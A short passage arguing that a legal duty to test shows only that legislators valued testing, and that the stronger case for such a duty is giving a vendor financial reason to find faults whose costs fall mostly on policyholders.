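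A legal duty to test shows that legislators thought testing worth requiring, not that testing works. A company can comply with a documented test that has almost no chance of finding the fault. Such a test has a d close to zero in the decision rule, so it is worth almost nothing however large the possible loss. The better argument for a legal duty is the gap between $6,000 and $54,000. When most of the damage would fall on policyholders, the vendor has little financial reason to look for the fault, and a legal duty can give it one.
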